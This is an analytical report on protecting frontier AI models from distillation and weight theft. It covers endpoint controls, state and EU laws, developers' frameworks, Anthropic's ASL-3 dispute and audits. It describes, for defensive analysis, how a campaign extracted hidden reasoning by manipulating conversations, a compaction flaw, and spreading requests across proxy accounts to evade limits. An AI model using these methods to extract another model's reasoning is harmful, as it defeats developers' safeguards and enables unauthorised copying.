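Many models work through a problem in text before they answer. This reasoning is especially useful for distillation, in which another model is trained on the first model's outputs, because the second model can learn the steps as well as the result. Developers therefore tend to show customers only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a campaign to extract this protected reasoning, which the company first detected in early July. The operators extracted the reasoning by manipulating conversations, without breaking encryption or getting into a database. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

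In October the security company Xint reported a related weakness in compaction, in which a service shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue it. Townsend (2026) explains in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that a flaw in OpenAI's version let researchers move reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. Hiding text from the customer is therefore not enough if another model will accept the text and can repeat it.

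### Why DLP and encryption don't help

Encrypted connections and trusted hardware don't prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on the endpoint's answers. The distiller has an account, so the service is supposed to send them answers. Encryption protects those answers on the way to the distiller's computer, and trusted hardware hides the weights but still returns the model's output.

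Data loss prevention (DLP) depends on distinguishing forbidden data from permitted data. It doesn't help against distillation because the answers a distiller collects are the product the company sells. Limits on outgoing traffic don't help either, because the amounts are small. A billion tokens is about 4 GB of text, spread over thousands of customers.

Memorised text is a partial exception, because a company can fingerprint its training data and block answers that match, as GitHub's Copilot can do for public code. However, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues found in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) that simple changes of style got memorised text past a filter that blocked only exact matches. A filter can also help an attacker, because a blocked answer confirms that the passage was in the training data.

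### What the controls on an endpoint achieve

| Measure | Partial weight recovery | Memorised training data | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Slow it down, because it takes very many queries | Limit bulk extraction, but a single passage needs few queries | Force the distiller to use more accounts |
| Account checks | Make it easier to ban the attacker | Help identify who asked | Raise the price of each account |
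| Output restrictions | Remove the cheap versions of the attack | Block exact copies | Hide the reasoning, but not the answers |
| Query monitoring | Can spot unusual settings | Can spot known tricks | Finds coordinated accounts, often after many answers have left |

Output restrictions work best against weight recovery because providers can withhold token probabilities, which few customers need. They work much less well against distillation, which uses the same output that customers pay for.

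Rate limits are also weak, because an attacker can spread requests across many accounts. Anthropic's figures average under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a month. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. If each sent only 100 requests a day, the network could collect 13 million answers in less than a week. A limit low enough to prevent this would drive away ordinary customers.

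Account checks make accounts more expensive for distillers. Anthropic has tightened the checks for educational, startup and security research accounts, which distillers used most often. But distillers can get around them through resellers, who mix distillation requests with those of genuine customers. Just Security reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. According to ASIS International, a US House committee found that Chinese users kept their access through proxies and resellers after American developers tightened their controls.

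Monitoring is more promising because it can reveal patterns across accounts. A single request for expert data analysis is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts with the same payment details are not. The NSA, CISA and the FBI suggest looking for new accounts that immediately hit their limits and for subscriptions used far more heavily than one person could manage. They also want developers, cloud providers and resellers to compare records, since each may see only part of a campaign. Monitoring can catch a campaign in progress, as Anthropic did with MiniMax's, but Anthropic had already counted millions of exchanges by then, and outsiders cannot know how many campaigns it missed.

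The agencies' most unusual suggestion is to alter answers slightly for suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. Savani, Trockman and colleagues tested a version of this in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) by changing how the model picks tokens in its reasoning. Models trained on the altered output learned less, but the original model's accuracy also fell. According to the advisory, distillers check answer quality to detect such changes. Some suspects will also be innocent customers, who would unknowingly pay for deliberately worse answers.

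A watermark in the endpoint's answers can at least provide evidence afterwards that another model was trained on them. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues reported in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that they could detect training on watermarked text with high confidence even when it made up only 5% of the training data. The test is easier when the suspect model is open, as most of the models from these six companies are.

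### How far a distilled copy falls short of stolen weights

An attacker who steals a model's weights has the original model, with all its abilities, once they can run it. Distillation, which trains another model on answers collected from the endpoint, also requires a capable model to train, the computers to train it and engineers who know how. The resulting model resembles the target on the topics the attacker's questions covered.

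For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters rated the imitations' answers about as highly as ChatGPT's. However, the imitations had mostly learned ChatGPT's style, and they had barely improved on tasks that the collected answers did not cover. A White House memo quoted by ASIS International similarly refers to copies that appear comparable "on select benchmarks".

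Distillation works much better when the training examples include full reasoning and the model being trained is already strong. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained Qwen-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on about 800,000 examples prepared with its much larger model R1. For comparison, it separately trained the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples.

| Test | R1 | Qwen-32B trained on R1's examples | Qwen-32B with reinforcement learning |
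|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 72.6% | 47.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 62.1% | 55.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.9% | 57.2% | 40.2% |

The distilled model came within 7 to 10 points of R1 on all three tests. This is a favourable case for distillation, because DeepSeek could use R1's complete reasoning and choose the best examples, and the tests cover the same kinds of problem as the training. The result still explains why developers work hard to hide their models' reasoning.

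The cost is also low enough to be attractive. At $15 per million tokens, 13 million exchanges producing 2,000 tokens each would cost $390,000, compared with the $78 million RAND cites for GPT-4's computing. Shared subscriptions would cost even less.

A developer can respond to distillation by banning accounts, changing what the service shows and releasing a better model, after which the distiller has to start collecting outputs again. These measures don't stop a thief who has the weights, because the thief needs nothing further from the developer. Either copy can lack the original's safeguards. A thief has to remove them with further training, but a distilled model may not learn the refusals if the distiller never asks about dangerous subjects.

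## What do standards and laws require, and how well do developers comply?

California can now fine large AI developers that do not follow their own published plans for protecting model weights, but the state does not decide what those plans contain. Detailed lists of measures come from standards bodies and security agencies, whose advice is voluntary, and from developers' own policies.

### State laws in the US

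California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer keeps people inside and outside the company from altering or transferring "unreleased model weights" without permission (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA database of AI laws, 2025).

SB 53 defines "model weight" but not "unreleased". The most natural reading is that weights are unreleased until the developer publishes them, so the clause would cover a model that customers use over the internet. A narrower reading, in which the duty ends when the model goes on sale, would make little sense because the number of copies grows at that point.

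New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same clause, except that a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the subject. Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires outside audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The table compares the three laws with the EU's AI Act.

| Law | Whom the security duty covers | Status in early December 2026 | Who can impose or seek penalties | Maximum penalty |
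|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | In force | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | Starts on 1 January 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | Starts on 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits only in 2028 | State attorney general | As in New York |
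| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 | European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the state laws apply even to developers based elsewhere if users in the state can reach the model. It estimates that a handful of models exceed the threshold, with about 30 projected to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A start-up that trains such a model but earns less than $500 million a year doesn't have to publish a framework.

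The security clauses in the state laws don't mention training data, and the laws don't cover a supplier such as Mercor, which holds other companies' data but trains no large model. Older laws that weren't written with training data in mind protect some of it. The EU's GDPR requires companies to secure personal data and report breaches, and trade-secret law protects grading instructions if their owner took reasonable steps to keep them secret.

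### Theft that nobody has to report

In California and New York, a developer may not have to report stolen weights. Both states require reports of "critical safety incidents", but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a company found that an intelligence agency had copied its best model, it would not have to report the theft under this clause until somebody was hurt, and by then it might be impossible to link the injury to the theft. California's whistleblower protections use a wider definition that includes loss of property, but that definition only affects which employees the law protects.

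When developers must report an incident, California gives them 15 days and New York 72 hours, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both states will publish yearly summaries of the incidents they review. These won't show much about how often weights are stolen, because most thefts would not meet the reporting criteria.

### Enforcement so far

SB 53 faced its first public test in February 2026. Nolan (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The complaint concerned safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model with strong hacking abilities, not the theft of weights. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little.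 He said a company needs to adopt a "voluntary safety plan" of its choice and be honest about it.

In September 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a POLITICO story. Bonta also has authority under a binding agreement, including security commitments, that OpenAI signed with the state when it restructured in 2025. Such an agreement can be more specific than a general law, but it binds only one company.

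The fines are probably too small to worry the companies concerned. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the lowest revenue at which SB 53's main duties apply. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million.

Penalties for breaking a published plan also give developers a reason to promise less. A company that writes "we will protect weights against corporate spies" takes a legal risk that a company writing "we use industry-standard protections" avoids. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing a particular limit on outgoing traffic into law, but a weaker one against basic duties that would hardly go out of date, such as keeping a list of every copy of the weights.

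Congress may replace the state laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models. The bill was still under negotiation in September.

### The EU's Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires, in broad terms, an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a model with systemic risk and for its physical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025) explains how developers can meet this requirement. The Code is optional, and developers may show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models or order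 recalls. For models already on the market when the rules began in August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

The Code is much more specific than the American laws. Developers who sign it agree to measures that include:

- keeping a register of all devices and locations that store weights, with an alert if somebody copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage
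- encrypting stored weights with at least 256-bit security, and decrypting them only into memory that does not keep its contents
- using trusted execution environments "as appropriate"
- checking at least every six months which people and programs may reach the weights
- limiting how fast interfaces with access to the weights can send out data
- running background checks on employees and contractors who have or might get access
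- installing EDR or intrusion detection on all networks and devices.

A developer may replace most of these with other measures that achieve the same objective, if it justifies the change to the AI Office. It also chooses its own "Security Goal", the list of attackers it means to stop, although the list must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. It explains in a confidential report how its measures meet the goal and how far they follow guidance such as RAND's, so the AI Office can learn much more than the public can. The Code also requires developers to report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days, even if no one has been injured.

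The Code exempts a model from these security commitments if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief gains little by stealing a model if they could download a better one. But open-weight models are less than a year behind closed ones, so a closed model could lose its protection under the Code within a year of its release. Its weights might still contain memorised training data, and a competitor could use them to learn how the company builds its models.

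The Code's security measures include checking training data for signs of tampering, but not preventing it from being copied.

### What the voluntary standards cover

The AI Controls Matrix is the broadest of the voluntary standards. Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework*. It assigns them to five roles: model providers, cloud providers, companies that build applications, companies that connect models and tools into services, and customers. A company lists the AI systems it needs to protect, then selects the controls that fit its role, puts them in place and checks the result with a 320-item questionnaire.

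The Model Security domain contains 13 controls, which cover the integrity of models, the protection of weights and the security of inference. These and the 14 device controls total 27, about 11% of the matrix. The rest cover areas such as general governance, staff and data centres, many of which also affect theft. This breadth suits a bank that uses several AI services, but a developer worried mainly about theft could score high overall and still have a serious weakness in one or two important controls.

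NIST, the US standards agency, has a general catalogue of security controls that federal agencies must use and many companies follow voluntarily. In August 2025 it proposed "overlays" that would select and adapt those controls for AI, including one for AI developers. A company using an overlay would not have to write a separate AI security programme, because the overlay builds on controls its auditors already know. NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) is more specific about theft. It recommends protecting weights and training data from unauthorised access, and for weights it suggests encryption, approval by more than one person and isolated networks.

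In May 2025 the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK published *AI Data Security*, which covers the data used to train and run AI. Its ten recommended practices include recording where data came from, signing each revised version, classifying data by sensitivity, encrypting it, storing it on certified devices and erasing old drives securely. It discusses three risks at length, namely unreliable suppliers, poisoned data and data that no longer resembles what the model processes in use, all of which concern whether data can be trusted. Encryption and access controls also prevent theft, but the guidance offers much less help to a company whose researchers need to read commissioned examples every day.

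| | California and New York | EU Code of Practice | AI Controls Matrix 1.1 | NIST's 2024 practices | *AI Data Security* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | No specific rule | EDR or intrusion detection; rules for portable drives | 14 controls | Harden developers' machines | Certified storage devices |
| Approved tools | No specific rule | Only required software may reach weights | A list of approved programs and services | Specify which development tools to use | Not covered |
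| DLP | No specific rule | Alerts when weights are copied to unmanaged devices | Required on managed devices, after a risk assessment | Monitor development systems for suspicious activity | Not covered, apart from classifying data |
| Weights | The developer describes its own practices | Register, encryption, access reviews | Part of the 13 Model Security controls | Encryption, several approvers, isolated networks | Not the main subject |
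| Training data | Not mentioned | Check for tampering | One of the categories for DLP rules | Protect from unauthorised access and changes | Provenance, signatures, encryption, secure deletion |

No document in the table sets a figure for the minimum time a theft should take, how quickly a company should detect one, or how much data may leave. A company can follow all of them and still have an egress limit high enough for someone to steal the weights in an afternoon.

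### Anthropic's promises

Anthropic has published more than most developers about how it protects model weights, which also makes it easier to criticise. In its May 2025 report, the company said it had met its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard. It had added more than 100 security controls, and 5.2% of its employees worked in security or closely related roles. In its policy at the time, Anthropic expected the standard to require roughly 5–10%.

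Both figures measure effort. A hundred controls could include ninety that do little to prevent theft, and 5.2% of a 1,000-person company is 52 people, who also have to protect customers' data and run the office network. The list of attackers is more informative because it defines what the controls should achieve. It includes corporate spies but leaves out states that target Anthropic specifically and employees who can get access to the weights. Anthropic added the exclusion for those employees on 14 May 2025, about a week before it declared that it met the standard.

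Some readers thought this exclusion undermined the rest of the promise. In the discussion described below, one commenter pointed out that criminals typically hack an insider and use their access. If the defences don't have to stop the insider, they may not stop a criminal using the insider's account either. Two-party control only partly addresses this problem.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version, which separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks all leading developers should do together. Anthropic now sets out its security goals in a roadmap, but it can revise them more easily than before. It describes its existing protections in regular risk reports, which contain more detail about individual controls than the old policy did, although the company redacts parts of them.

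### The dispute over cloud providers' staff

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. The argument has four steps:

1. The policy promised protection against "corporate espionage teams", with no exception for those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. Anthropic's models run in many of these three companies' data centres, so the weights must be there too.
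3. If a senior executive at one of them approved a theft, its staff could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights.

Habryka put the chance that any of the three companies would attempt such a theft within a year at only about 6%. The complaint was that Anthropic had made a promise it could not keep.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections extended to all deployment environments, including the cloud, and that the company had made no exceptions. He declined to discuss specific partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, replied that the policy did not cover this kind of attack, because people at a cloud provider who have access count as insiders. He cited CISA's definition of an insider, which is not limited to employees.

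Their disagreement is over the policy's definition of sophisticated insiders as those with access to "systems that process model weights". Habryka argued that if this included cloud providers' staff, the exclusion would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas most readers would have assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky said he had in mind people with authorised access to weights, and doubted that thousands of people at the partners had it. He wasn't sure why the policy used different words.

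This clarification helps Anthropic less than it might seem to. If the policy excludes only people with authorised access, Anthropic still promised to stop a data centre manager who lacks it. Whether Anthropic kept that promise would then depend on whether the manager could take the weights. Karnofsky guessed that taking them would be quite difficult, but he wasn't confident.

Another commenter defended the cloud providers by citing Amazon's Nitro system, which gives no Amazon employee a way to read customers' data. The security company NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would compromise Amazon's claims. The review is good evidence that an ordinary administrator acting alone could not read the data, but much weaker evidence that the system would withstand the attack Habryka described, in which the provider's leadership helps people tamper with the hardware. TEE.fail showed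 that attackers with physical access can defeat comparable protections.

Habryka seems to have the better case about what the policy's text means. The policy listed "internal employees" among the attackers it covered, and a reader would not expect "insider" to include an executive at a competitor. Karnofsky is more convincing about the practical danger. He was mainly worried about terrorists and other small groups at this level of capability, and a cloud provider caught stealing a customer's model would face prosecution and lose other customers' trust. The policy may therefore have been adequate for the danger it was written for, even though it promised more than the company delivered.

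Nobody outside Anthropic and its partners can determine whether Anthropic complied, because the contracts, access records and test results are confidential. Karnofsky promised to argue for clearer wording in the next version. He also concluded that the policy had probably contained too much detail, since it is hard to know in advance which measures will make most sense, though Habryka could not have found the inconsistency without that detail.

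### What other developers promise

Other large developers have also published frameworks, partly because SB 53 now requires it. The frameworks differ in how precisely they describe weight security.

| Document | What it promises or recommends | How an outsider could judge it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | Stronger security controls once a model reaches "High" capability, with types of control such as access management and outside audits | Could check that a type of control exists, but has no named attacker to measure it against |
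| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) | RAND's security levels 2 to 4, depending on what the model can do | Could compare the company's controls with RAND's published lists |
| xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) | Enough security to stop a motivated attacker who doesn't work for a state | Could ask a skilled team to attempt a theft |
| Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) | Protection against theft of high-risk models as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable | Would first have to decide what is practicable |

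Google DeepMind's levels are the easiest to compare with other work, but they are recommendations for the whole industry. The company argues that one developer's security does little good if others don't match it. This is partly right, because a thief who wants a dangerous capability will go to the least secure company that has it. But the argument doesn't apply to a company's own commercial losses, which good security reduces whatever its rivals do.

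OpenAI's most detailed security publications since the Hugging Face break-in describe how it contains its own models. Some of those measures, such as blocking outgoing traffic from research clusters, also make theft harder, but OpenAI has not published an estimate of how much harder.

### What certificates, audits and ratings can show

Most large developers hold security certificates, such as ISO 27001, or have SOC 2 reports. For ISO 27001, an auditor checks that the company has a system for identifying and managing security risks. For SOC 2, an accounting firm checks whether the company has the controls it describes and, in the more demanding version, whether they worked over several months. Both can help a customer check that a supplier has routine controls, such as removing former employees' accounts, but neither requires the auditor to test those controls by attempting a theft. The full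 SOC 2 report normally goes only to customers who agree to keep it confidential.

Auditors also work from samples, which usually reveal habitual carelessness but often miss the few exceptions that a thief would use. Suppose employees made 10,000 requests for access to weights in a year, and 100 were granted without a proper second approval. An auditor who checks 25 requests at random has a 22% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵) of finding at least one of them. If 1,000 requests had lacked that approval, the chance would be 93%.

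A company can assess itself against the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix by answering a questionnaire, or have an outsider assess it. The Alliance calls for independent assessments at least once a year and follow-up checks that the company has fixed the problems they found. But it advises model developers to focus on training data quality, bias, robustness and ethical compliance. An assessor who followed only that list could overlook the risk of weight theft.

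Illinois will be the first US state to require audits. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must get all the material it needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to Wilson Sonsini. The public will see a summary and a redacted report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. These requirements go well beyond those in California, where a developer can redact passages to protect its cybersecurity and only has to explain why and keep the original for five years.

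The audits still have two limitations. The auditor will judge whether the developer substantially complied with the law and its own framework, so a company that promises little could pass more easily than one that promises a lot. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois bans financial conflicts of interest, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. A federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee auditors, according to DLA Piper (2026). That would help with competence and discourage leniency, since auditors would have a license to lose.

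Outside ratings cover more companies but are based on less information. In July 2025 the French organisation SaferAI scored developers' risk management, giving Anthropic 35% and OpenAI 33%, the two highest scores. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave both companies a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The raters rely mainly on published documents, though the institute also sends companies a questionnaire. A company that explains its security well can therefore score higher than a more secure company that publishes less. Both ratings also combine security with many other subjects, so an overall grade can change for reasons unrelated to the security of model weights.

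Test results would be better evidence. The EU's Code calls for frequent attacks by hired testers, and developers must give the AI Office any available reports from outside security reviews. Companies have good reason to withhold such reports from the public while a weakness is still open, because a thief could use them to plan an attack. They have much less reason once they have fixed it. A developer could publish how many attempts its testers made in the previous year, how many reached a copy of the weights, and how long its staff took to notice.
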